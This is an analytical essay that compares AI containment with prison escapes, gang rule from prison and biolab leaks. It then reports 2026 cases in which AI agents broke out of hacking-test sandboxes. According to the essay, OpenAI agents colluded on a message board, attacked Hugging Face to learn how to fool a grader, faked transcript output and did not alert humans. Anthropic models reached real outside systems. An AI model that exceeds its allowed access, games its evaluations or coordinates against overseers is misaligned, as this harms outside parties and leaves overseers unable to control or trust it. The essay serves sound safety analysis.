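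The best-documented exception is the escape of two murderers from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York, in June 2015. Catherine Leahy Scott, the state's Inspector General, published a 150-page report on it a year later. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*, her investigators conducted more than 175 interviews, including with the surviving escapee and the employee who helped. Both had reasons to make themselves look good, but the investigators could check much of what they said against records.

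Joyce Mitchell, who was 51 and married, was a civilian supervisor in the prison's tailor shop, where Richard Matt and David Sweat worked. Sweat was serving life without parole for killing a sheriff's deputy. A retired State Police officer told A&E that the men cultivated the relationship over many months before they suggested escaping and taking her with them. By then she was hiding sexual contact with Matt and nude photographs she had given Sweat, both of which she later admitted. She eventually brought the men contraband that they used to escape. NBC New York reported that she told investigators she was "caught up in the fantasy" and had enjoyed the attention and "the thought of a different life".

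Mitchell later described herself as a victim of sexual assault, as Fowler (2015) reported in September of that year. If she helped the men partly out of fear, her case is weaker evidence of what a captive can achieve with words alone.

The prison had plenty of warning. Mitchell openly ignored her supervisors while she pursued the relationships, according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016). Officials were investigating her and Sweat by February 2015, four months before the escape, but didn't interview the relevant witnesses, according to Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape*. They concluded that they had too little evidence to act, according to sources cited in Margolin and Katersky's *Female New York Prison Employee Was Investigated For Alleged Relationship* (2015). Officers at the front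 gate didn't do the required searches of employees' bags, and others skipped the night counts or did them carelessly.

The Inspector General found that more than 400 required checks should have exposed Sweat's preparations, and that a single one done properly would have stopped the escape. If each check had independently had only a 1% chance of being done properly, the chance that all 400 would fail would have been 0.99^400, or about 2%. The failures much more likely had a common cause, which the Inspector General identified as a "culture of complacency". Adding another check under those conditions would achieve almost nothing. The report also calls the two men "particularly cunning and resourceful", as WTSP quotes it, but they didn't need those qualities to get past checks that officers never carried out.

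Clinton's lack of earlier escapes may have made its staff more complacent. Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* describes the June breakout as the first in the prison's 150-year history, so until then staff had good statistical reason to expect no escape on any given night.

Matt and Sweat got out in the early hours of 6 June. Mitchell had agreed to meet them with a vehicle, and the plan was for Matt to kill her husband, who also worked at the prison. Instead of meeting them, she went to a hospital, complaining of a panic attack. Her lawyer said that everything changed when she "realized who she was dealing with", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *N.Y. prison worker pleads guilty to aiding killers' escape* (2015). The men had persuaded her over months to commit a serious crime, but their influence failed on the night of the escape.

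Matt and Sweat had no car, so they fled into the forest on foot, hid in empty hunting cabins and later separated. More than 1,100 officers searched for them, at a cost of over $1 million a day, according to an Associated Press report carried by Police1. A Border Patrol agent shot and killed Matt on 26 June. Two days later a state police sergeant saw Sweat jogging along a road, shot him twice and captured him two miles from the Canadian border, ICE (2015) and Courthouse News reported. The two men killed nobody during their three weeks outside.

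Mitchell received a sentence of two years and four months to seven years. Gene Palmer, a guard who had passed a package to the men, got six months in jail, though the authorities don't believe he knew about the escape plan. The state forced the superintendent to retire. Dozens of prisoners who had nothing to do with the escape complained that guards had abused or threatened them after it.

In 2017, another woman who worked in Clinton's tailor shop, Denise Prell, had a romantic relationship with a prisoner. She brought him beef jerky, sweets and cash, and used a false name and a prepaid phone to avoid detection. BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) adds that the corrections department had chosen her to advise the actress who played Mitchell in a television series about the escape, so she almost certainly knew how such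 a relationship could end. This time an officer noticed that she was behaving strangely, and the police arrested her before anyone got out. Surprise inspections at Clinton and three other prisons also found officers' mattresses, alarm clocks and a hammock.

Unlike the players in a two-hour AI-box game, the men had months, and each favour gave Mitchell another secret to protect. They met her only because the prison put them to work. But she could also see and touch them, which was evidently a large part of the attraction.

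### Gangs that rule from prison

A prisoner can also hurt people without leaving. Gang leaders send orders through visitors and letters, which prisons usually have to allow, and through smuggled phones. Prison staff in England and Wales found 15,375 mobile phones in the year to March 2026, more than one for every six prisoners, and recorded 1,497 drone incidents. Smuggled phones fall slightly outside the definition of influence from inside because they aren't a permitted channel.

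The most powerful example is Brazil's Primeiro Comando da Capital (First Command of the Capital), or PCC, which prisoners founded in the state of São Paulo in 1993. In May 2006, officials moved several hundred prisoners, including the gang's leaders, to a more secure prison. Prisoners then rebelled in more than 70 prisons, while members outside attacked police officers, police stations and buses. The leaders were in custody the whole time. A widely cited count gives 564 people shot dead in the state over about ten days, 59 of them police officers or other public officials. Human rights groups blame police reprisals for many of the other deaths.

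The political scientist Benjamin Lessing explains this kind of power in *Counterproductive Punishment* (2017). A drug dealer who expects to go to prison has a reason to obey the gang that controls it, because its members can protect or hurt him once he is inside. If police start arresting more dealers and he thinks his chance of going to prison has risen from 10% to 50%, the gang's threat becomes five times as serious to him, even though nothing has changed inside the prison. Mass arrests and longer sentences, which are meant to weaken gangs, can therefore give them more power outside prison.

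In *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), David Skarbek, who studies the economics of prison life, describes how the Mexican Mafia, a prison gang, taxes street dealers in Southern California who expect to spend time in the county jails. It has far less hold over people who don't expect to go to jail. Skarbek argues that such gangs grew because prisons became too large and too full of strangers for prisoners to rely on one another's reputations. The gangs settled disputes and enforced deals where officials couldn't or wouldn't.

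These organisations rely on more than violence to hold together. In a 2019 study, Lessing and Graham Denyer Willis examined hundreds of documents that the Brazilian authorities had seized from the PCC. The gang supplied drugs on credit, kept careful records and used the profits to help members' families. Its punishments for unpaid debts were overwhelmingly nonviolent. Members mostly complied because they thought the rules were fair and didn't want a bad reputation.

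The gangs are strong evidence that confinement doesn't always prevent harm, but weaker evidence about what a physically weak agent could do. A PCC leader may never use violence himself, but he has thousands of followers who will. People outside obey the gang partly because they expect to be imprisoned with its members someday. A confined AI would need some other hold over people, which might be payment or the expectation of needing its help later. Keeping records and managing credit are the parts of the PCC's business that a language model could do well.

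### An orangutan and an octopus

Animals get out too, although they understand far less about their cages than the people who build them. In 1968, keepers at the zoo in Omaha, Nebraska, repeatedly found an orangutan called Fu Manchu outside his enclosure. The head keeper, Jerry Stones, assumed that his staff were leaving a door unlocked and was ready to sack somebody. Then the keepers caught the ape opening it himself and discovered that he had been hiding a tool between escapes.

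The best-known version of the story is in Eugene Linden's *The Parrot's Lament* (1999), published about thirty years after the escapes. There is little reason to doubt that Fu Manchu got out several times, but his intentions are much less certain. He may have deliberately deceived his keepers, as people tell the story, or he may have kept a useful object without meaning to fool them.

Inky, an octopus at the National Aquarium of New Zealand in Napier, disappeared from his tank in 2016 after staff mistakenly left the lid slightly open. In the morning they found a wet trail across the floor to a drain that emptied into the sea. Nobody saw him go or found him afterwards, so nobody knows whether he survived, or whether he wanted freedom, as newspapers around the world reported, or was just exploring.

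We can't work out an escape rate from these two stories. No worldwide count of zoo escapes per animal held exists to compare with the prison figures, and news reports leave out the octopuses that stay in their tanks. But the two cases do show that a captive can get out without being cleverer than its keepers in general. Fu Manchu was good with his hands and had nothing else to do all day. Inky could fit through gaps too small for any human, an ability that came more from his body than his mind.

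### No captive has been much smarter than its keepers

Confinement generally works on people. Almost nobody escapes from a modern closed prison that follows its own rules, and such prisons manage this without killing or isolating everyone they hold.

No prison has ever held someone far more intelligent than the institution running it, so no statistical method can estimate how often such a captive would escape. Plenty of prisoners are cleverer than the guard on their landing, but the guard has colleagues, written rules and the benefit of what earlier guards learned. Tegmark's adult held by kindergartners would be an exception, but that is a thought experiment. The nearest historical case may be Colditz, the castle where Germany collected Allied officers who had already escaped from other camps. Around thirty of them got home, out of a population that was usually in the hundreds, which is far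 above any modern prison's rate. They were trained, organised and highly motivated, but probably no more intelligent than the Germans guarding them.

This missing case makes the prison figures look more reassuring than they should for a superintelligence. It is hard to say how much more, because most escapes, such as walking away from a work squad or not coming back from leave, take very little intelligence. Greater intelligence would matter most at the secure perimeters where ordinary prisoners almost always fail, and it might also help a captive notice which officer isn't doing the checks.

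Lack of physical strength makes escape harder for a program than for a human prisoner, but perhaps not much harder. Only 0.7% of the federal escape cases sentenced in 2023 involved force or the threat of it, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Escape Offenses*. Most escapers do need to be able to walk, however. A program can't walk out through an unlocked door, though it might be able to leave through an open network connection.

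Motives also differ. Most prisoners will eventually be released, and an escape can turn a few weeks in jail into years in prison. Peterson has found that people with long sentences left to serve may be more likely to run. An AI that had no release date and didn't fear punishment would be more like Sweat, who was already serving life without parole when a judge gave him another 7 to 14 years for escaping. But a program might not mind being confined at all, unlike nearly every prisoner.

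An AI's keepers have powers that no prison governor has. They can read every message it sends, erase its memory after each conversation, test a copy of it under hundreds of different conditions and switch it off without a trial. These are large advantages if they use them. Clinton's officers could search bags and look into cells, but did not always do so. AI developers also have a much shorter history of mistakes to learn from than prisons do. Absconds in England and Wales fell from 1,301 in the year to March 2004 to 57 in the year to March 2025, which suggests that keepers can improve a great deal, though this improvement took two decades.

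However, the prison could easily have kept Matt and Sweat away from Mitchell, since it could do without a tailor shop, whereas an AI company can't keep its model away from everyone.

Of everything in the record of prison escapes, the high recapture rate applies least to a program. An escaped prisoner has only one body, needs food, and may be recognised by people who have seen his face in the news. A program needs computers and electricity, and its use of them may give it away, but it could run in several places at once. Its escape might also go unnoticed, because if it copied itself out, the original would still be there, as when someone carries a virus out of a laboratory. Any officer who looked at Sweat's bed would have seen that he was gone.

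## Escapes from high-security laboratories

A confined virus is even less capable than a confined program. It can't move by itself, persuade anyone or notice an open door. Laboratory staff know that it is dangerous, have training and written rules, and almost never want it to get out. Since a virus can't outwit them, an escape is evidence only about the institution. Laboratory accidents therefore give some idea of how often careful organisations fail to contain something that isn't trying to escape.

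Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4). At BSL-1, people can work at open benches with microbes that don't make healthy adults ill. BSL-2 covers germs such as *Salmonella* and adds protective clothing, restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that makes splashes or sprays. BSL-3 is for germs that can kill people who breathe them in, so the ventilation keeps air flowing into the room rather than out. BSL-4 is for the deadliest germs, such as Ebola, and staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the germs inside sealed cabinets. There were 51 BSL-4 laboratories operating in 2023, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Nobody knows how many BSL-3 laboratories there are, but the number is at least in the thousands.

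### How many escapes are on record

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest recent count of escapes. The researchers searched medical journals and three collections of accident reports, in English, Chinese and German. They found 309 infections among people who worked or studied in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes, four of which never got past the laboratory's outer barrier.

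A few large events dominate both totals. One outbreak of *Salmonella* among American students and laboratory staff accounts for 109 of the infections. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that usually spreads from livestock. The other 15 escapes together caused fewer than 25 known human cases, and at least half of the 16 infected nobody, so the average of about 660 cases per escape is misleading.

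Of the 309 infections, 238 occurred in the United States, probably because Americans do a lot of this research and publish their accidents. Blacksell and colleagues warn that their figures may be only "the tip of the iceberg". *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a newer review, counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Three extra years can hardly explain a total more than twice as large, so the count must depend heavily on how researchers search and what they include.

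*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events, including a few deliberate attacks. It covers only pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. The search wasn't systematic, and the table has some errors, such as classing smallpox as a bacterium. Manheim and Lewis call the list a "generously underestimated lower bound". Accidents may go unreported because the worker could be blamed, the laboratory could lose its funding, or the government could be embarrassed. Many of the American accidents on the list came to light only because a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, asked universities for records covering 2003 to 2006, so a cluster of accidents in those years partly reflects the period the group asked about.

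Manheim and Lewis also describe an anonymous survey of Belgian laboratories covering 2007 to 2012. Belgium had publicly reported three laboratory infections, and the survey found another 74 to 95 that had not been reported. Of these unreported infections, 19 to 26 involved a pathogen in the second-highest risk class, while none of the three reported ones did.

Legally required reports give a more detailed and less frightening picture. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) lists 71 confirmed exposures at Canada's 1,052 licensed facilities, which led to one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, received 215 reports of releases in 2023. One worker fell ill, and nothing spread outside a laboratory. Most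 failures of confinement evidently do no harm, so a count of harmful escapes misses nearly all of these failures.

### Smallpox, SARS and foot-and-mouth disease

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox in September 1978, after doctors had eliminated the disease everywhere outside laboratories. She worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory that she seems never to have entered. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Her father died of an apparent heart attack while in quarantine, and the head of the laboratory killed himself. Official investigators thought the virus had probably travelled through a poorly maintained service duct. At the university's trial, however, expert witnesses argued that this was unlikely, and the court acquitted the university. Nobody has established how the virus reached her. An earlier smallpox outbreak, in 1966,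 also began with a photographer at the university's medical school.

SARS, a lung disease that killed nearly 800 people, was under control by July 2003. Within a year it had infected laboratory workers in three places, including a student at a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore and a researcher at a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan. Both recovered without infecting anyone else, according to the World Health Organization's *Disease Outbreak News*.

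The third escape, from the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, was worse. Two researchers fell ill in late March and mid-April 2004. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) noted on 5 May that neither was known to have worked with live SARS virus. Most likely, staff tried to kill a batch of virus, failed, and then used it in an ordinary laboratory. The first researcher's mother nursed her and died, and a hospital nurse also fell ill, according to UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says*. CDC's *SARS Update* (2004) reports nine cases and one death, while Blacksell and colleagues count 11 cases. China first reported the outbreak on 22 April, about four weeks after the first researcher fell ill, and closed the laboratory the next day.

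In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey, where two laboratories worked with the virus. The virus spreads quickly among cattle and pigs but hardly ever infects people. Manheim and Lewis report that one laboratory treated its wastewater with citric acid, which was known to be insufficient. The pipes to the final treatment plant therefore had to be as secure as the laboratory, but nobody properly inspected or maintained them. An independent review found that they had very likely leaked. No people died, but farmers lost their herds and Britain had to restrict meat exports for several months.

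### Mostly lapses

The Pirbright escape was a lapse because nobody had repaired the broken pipes that were supposed to contain the virus. The Beijing escape was also a lapse if the attempt to kill the virus failed, because the staff then had no suitable barrier around it. The Birmingham escape was a lapse if the virus came through the duct, but we don't know that it did.

Blacksell and colleagues attribute ten of their 16 escapes to procedural errors and one, Pirbright, to an engineering failure. They give no cause for the other five. They also attribute 69% of the infections to procedural errors, but that figure includes suspected errors as well as proven ones. The deadliest weapons-programme accident on Manheim and Lewis's list, which they say killed more than 100 people, also resulted from a procedural error. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk after a misunderstanding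 about a filter that workers had removed for cleaning.

Clear breaches are hard to find. The closest example may be a researcher in Australia who caught dengue from a laboratory mosquito in 2011 despite wearing the right protective equipment and apparently making no mistake. Some unexplained infections may also be breaches. Some workers learn from a routine blood test that they had been infected, though they remember no accident.

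There has been at least one deliberate release. In 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. Investigators concluded that the sender was a government scientist who had taken the anthrax from his own laboratory. An employee of an AI developer could likewise let a model out for reasons unrelated to anything the model said.

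Most laboratory escapes result from human lapses, because a pathogen can't plan and gets out only when people leave a way open. Laboratory records therefore couldn't include many cases of a pathogen defeating sound containment. An agent that searched for gaps would find the same lapses sooner, and might also get past barriers that would hold a virus indefinitely.

### From one laboratory to many

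Researchers calculate the escape rate per laboratory rather than per virus, because a single flask can hold billions of viruses. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) counts four undetected or unreported infections at American BSL-3 laboratories between 2004 and 2010. An average of 292 registered laboratories operated during those seven years, which makes 2,044 laboratory-years. The rate is 4/2,044, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

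They then imagined ten laboratories working for ten years on flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. By the formula for repeated trials, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^(10 × 10) ≈ 0.18

or 18%. This assumes that every laboratory has the same risk each year, that accidents are independent, and that the rate from 2004 to 2010 still applies. It also counts every undetected or unreported infection as an escape, because the worker goes home with it. Two things make the rate too low. The 292 laboratories include some at BSL-2 and BSL-4, although all four infections happened at BSL-3, and infections that nobody ever discovered can't be among the four. On the other hand, laboratories handling pandemic flu might take more care than most.

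The 0.2% estimate is also based on only four events, so chance could have made it too high or too low. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%, which would put the ten-year figure between 5% and 40%.

Experts disagree by far more than that. The table below applies the same formula to four different rates. The highest rate comes from the US government's first risk assessment for an animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, which implied a 70% chance of an escape over 50 years. The government later cut this to 0.11%, which a National Research Council committee called "overly optimistic". The virologist Ron Fouchier calculated the lowest rate for his own laboratory. Klotz (2015) replied in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* with results for 30 laboratories, including his own guess for those with rigorous safety practices.

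| Source of the rate | Chance of escape per laboratory per year | 10 laboratories over 10 years | 30 laboratories over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US estimate for the Kansas laboratory | 2.4% | 91% | Over 99% |
| Klotz and Sylvester | 0.2% | 18% | 45% |
| Klotz's guess for rigorous laboratories | 0.02% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Fouchier | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

Estimates of the chance of a pandemic differ even more. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, cites one estimate of between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year. Fouchier started from the same data, subtracted the effect of his safety measures, and arrived at one pandemic every 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million, even though laboratories have kept records for decades and pathogens behave much the same from year to year, so we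 shouldn't expect a better estimate for a superintelligence.

An escaped germ also has to spread before it can do much harm. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 11 infections reported to the American authorities between 2004 and 2010, none of which killed anyone or spread to a second person. A more contagious germ could spread much further. Cohen and colleagues simulated a community of 1,000 people in which one laboratory worker catches a virus like the one that caused Covid-19. In 42% of the simulations, at least 50 people caught it within 100 days. Testing the laboratory's staff weekly cut that to between 20% and 30%, depending on how good the tests were and how quickly infected workers went into isolation. High-security laboratories don't normally do such routine testing. Klotz and Sylvester would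 go further and quarantine staff after long shifts before letting them go home.

### How far the comparison goes

A virus escapes from a leaky laboratory only by chance, for example if it is in a drain when the drain leaks. An AI agent trying to escape could test every connection it had, and test them again after each software update. Unlike virologists, its operators also provide abilities that could help it escape, such as running programs. Smallpox is no more capable than it was in 1978, so a barrier that held it then should still hold it, but a new AI model may get past barriers that held the previous one.

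In other ways, the program is easier to confine. A virus copies itself inside anyone it infects, invisibly and without equipment, whereas a model can copy itself only if it can reach its own files and a computer able to run them. Nobody can trace a single virus's path through a building, which is why it is still unknown how Parker was infected. AI developers can keep logs and rerun the same test a thousand times to see how often a model tries to escape. Virologists can't run an equivalent test because they would have to infect their staff deliberately. Switching the model off is also much simpler than isolating hundreds of people, though it works only on copies that the developer controls.

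The 0.2% laboratory rate can't be treated as a minimum for AI. An intelligent agent would be sure to escape at least as often as a virus only if the barriers leaked equally and the keepers were equally careful. The barriers differ, since a virus can get through a crack too small to see, while a program can't send messages through an unplugged cable. The kinds of mistake are more likely to carry over, because people make them whatever they are guarding. They put off repairs, assume that an earlier step has made something harmless, or lose track of what they have. After Birmingham, governments reduced the laboratories allowed to keep smallpox to two, which was a sensible way to lower the total risk, but in 2014 staff moving laboratories at the US National Institutes of Health found old vials of smallpox in a cold store.

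### The rules that AI testing lacks

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels, which require stricter protections for more dangerous models, on the American biosafety levels (Fortune, 2025).

In July 2026, after an OpenAI model left its test environment and broke into another company's servers, *What went wrong*, by the CNN journalist Hadas Gold, compared AI testing with research on dangerous viruses. Gold wrote that biologists work under strict regulations to prevent escapes, but "no such rules exist" for AI agents. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told her that companies should isolate risky tests more aggressively. That might mean flying engineers to a data centre to connect directly instead of through the cloud, and providing a manual way to cut a model's network access. Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, called for strong safeguards and said people should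 treat the incident as a "warning shot". Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, doubted that companies would act alone, because security controls would slow them down relative to competitors without such controls.

The biological rules have more gaps than Gold's comparison suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the United States has no overarching laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties, apart from the programme for certain listed pathogens and toxins. Federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research, and most frontier AI companies fund their research privately. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents.

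Canada's system for reporting laboratory accidents would be a better model for AI than the average country's. Laboratories there need a licence and must report exposures even when nobody falls ill, so officials know how many accidents there were and how many laboratories could have had one. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to report every time a model gets past a barrier in testing, along with the number of tests they ran.

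## AI systems that reached the outside world

Several AI developers reported in 2026 that a model had got out of a test environment, though no law required them to. Most of the cases began with a capture-the-flag exercise, which developers use to measure how good a new model is at hacking before they release it. The developer puts the model in a sandbox and tells it to break into a target computer and bring back a piece of secret text called the flag. The developer usually turns off the filters that stop customers from using the model for attacks, because the test is supposed to measure what the model can do without them. The sandbox is then the main protection for everybody else's computers.

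These cases are better documented than most prison escapes because the developers have transcripts of the models' actions and of the reasoning each model wrote as it worked. But the developers also decide what to publish, and they have reputations to protect. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has examined some of the records independently. Its president, Chris Painter, told senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

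### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a hacking test called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. Within days, hundreds of them were attacking the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in running the test.

OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents had got online through a previously unknown flaw. The barrier was in place and working as OpenAI had set it up, so the escape was a breach. Once online, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. According to OpenAI's later technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran their own programs in 41 places on Hugging Face's live systems, downloaded four private code repositories, and took private data, posting a little of it on public pages. In less than 13 hours they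 went from running code in one place to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They also used strangers' accounts on four other services and got deep into OpenAI's own research network, though OpenAI says that this did not affect its customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and locked the agents out on 13 July. It contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported, and announced the attack on 16 July. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The day after the announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI didn't find evidence that the intruders were its own models until 20 July, after an alert about odd activity on its own network, by which time the models had been online for 12 days.

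The attack had mostly died down before Hugging Face acted. Greenblatt and two METR researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, found that many of the agents, including those organising the attack, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Some outside process had probably cut them off. This was luck, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack.

OpenAI then stopped the test, and by 25 July it had shut down the research model responsible for most of the attack. It encrypted the model and barred researchers from using it. OpenAI could still switch the model off because it ran on the company's machines, even though the agents had been sending commands to outside computers.

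There had been warnings since 8 May, when an agent with a spreadsheet task that it couldn't complete offline tried and failed to reach the internet. By 13 May agents in training were leaving one another notes, and by 26 May some were getting online. On 27 June, staff followed up an alert and found agents misusing a shared service during an ExploitGym run, but the staff on duty decided not to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company took the service offline, fixed the problem it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were online again the next day.

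The research model was trained while the agents had their earlier message board and internet access, so it may have learned that looking for such things was useful. No one knew of a flaw in the barrier before it failed in July. The decision to keep testing in June is harder to defend, and resembles the complacency at the Clinton prison.

### What the agents were after

An estimated 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym targets were impossible to break into by the method the rules required. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another and set up the message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI wasn't using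 it, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags.

Greenblatt and his colleagues had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as seeking to help their peers. Most had more than one reason. OpenAI had said in its first notice that the models were after the test's solutions, which was at most part of the reason.

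The agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the task's scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% joined in. The investigators found one that refused because the activity was malicious. They found none that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it.

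Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, and other agents pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. These sacrifices helped the agents achieve things together that probably none of them would have managed alone. This is unexpected given Omohundro's argument that an agent should protect its ability to keep working.

The agents were willing to break into a company's computers, but they had more scruples about dealing with people. One agent found that it could email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It first asked for consent on the message board, but another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The agents hardly used persuasion, the escape route that Vinge and Yudkowsky worried about most.

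The investigation had limits. It relied on about 1,300 transcripts, many far too long for a person to read, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents. These ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The agents under investigation had also faked output in at least 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests of ways to trick the scorer, and the investigators saw little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. But keepers who rely on a transcript need to know that the agent can't change it.

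### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic added a fourth in September. In all four cases, the model had been told that it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was connected by mistake.

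| Model | What went wrong with the exercise | What the model reached | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable | An outside machine and one person's personal information | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Several hundred rows of a live database, some of which it changed | The company's system stopped responding |
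| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned an attack that relied on a public software repository | 15 outside systems, which installed its malicious software, and a security company's live database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | One outside company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

When the early Opus 4.6 found that its target was gone, it tried to end the exercise, but another configuration mistake had disabled the command for doing so. It tried to stop seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into someone else's machine.

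Anthropic didn't find the Opus 4.6 case, which dated from January, until August. It found the other three on 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. Of the three organisations affected in those cases, the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed either. Only the public software repository reacted at the time, and its security systems removed Mythos 5's software within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed the software belonged to security companies that check new software in isolation, which limited the damage. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks.

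The July cases involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those that Anthropic reviewed. The chance that a model will attack a real system when it gets the opportunity could be higher, because many of the runs may have offered no open connection and no reason to look for one. The first count was also too low, because Anthropic's search had missed a batch of transcripts that included the January case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, although it depends on Claude's ability to recognise misbehaviour by other copies of Claude.

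### Running the tests again

Anthropic built exercises with a fake internet to measure how often its models would behave like this. A model could get the flag only by breaking the rules, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. In a second set of exercises, a model had to do ordinary programming work that it couldn't finish without testing or crossing the limits of its sandbox.

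| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary in programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that its newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5. They did, but in the hacking exercise they still did worse than Opus 4.7, which is older. The improvement in the programming exercises is clearer, and 0% for Mythos 5.1 is impressive. (Anthropic also calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.)

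The absolute numbers deserve less trust than the comparisons, because an AI simulated the surroundings and was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Every model that did something severely harmful had also said, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. It's hard to blame a model for harming something it correctly believes is fake, but Mythos 5 had wrongly come to the same conclusion while acting on the real internet.

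Anthropic also built a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its ordinary models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that the tendency to attack comes at least partly from training and that developers can influence it.

In July's most encouraging case, the research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of the replays Anthropic ran from that moment. Each replay lasted up to ten steps. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten steps, it would have about a 49% chance of stopping within 120 steps (1 − 0.945^12). But if the same cause kept it going each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

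Simple changes to the instructions had large effects. When the researchers told this model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Opus 4.7 went on to access the real company's site in about 69% of replays, but in none after a firm note that access was prohibited. Reminders became less effective over time, however. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when it had just read a reminder of the rules, and in 40% when the reminder had come three turns earlier. Rules stated only once, at the start of a run lasting many hours, will probably have little effect by the end.

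### Faulty tests or misaligned models

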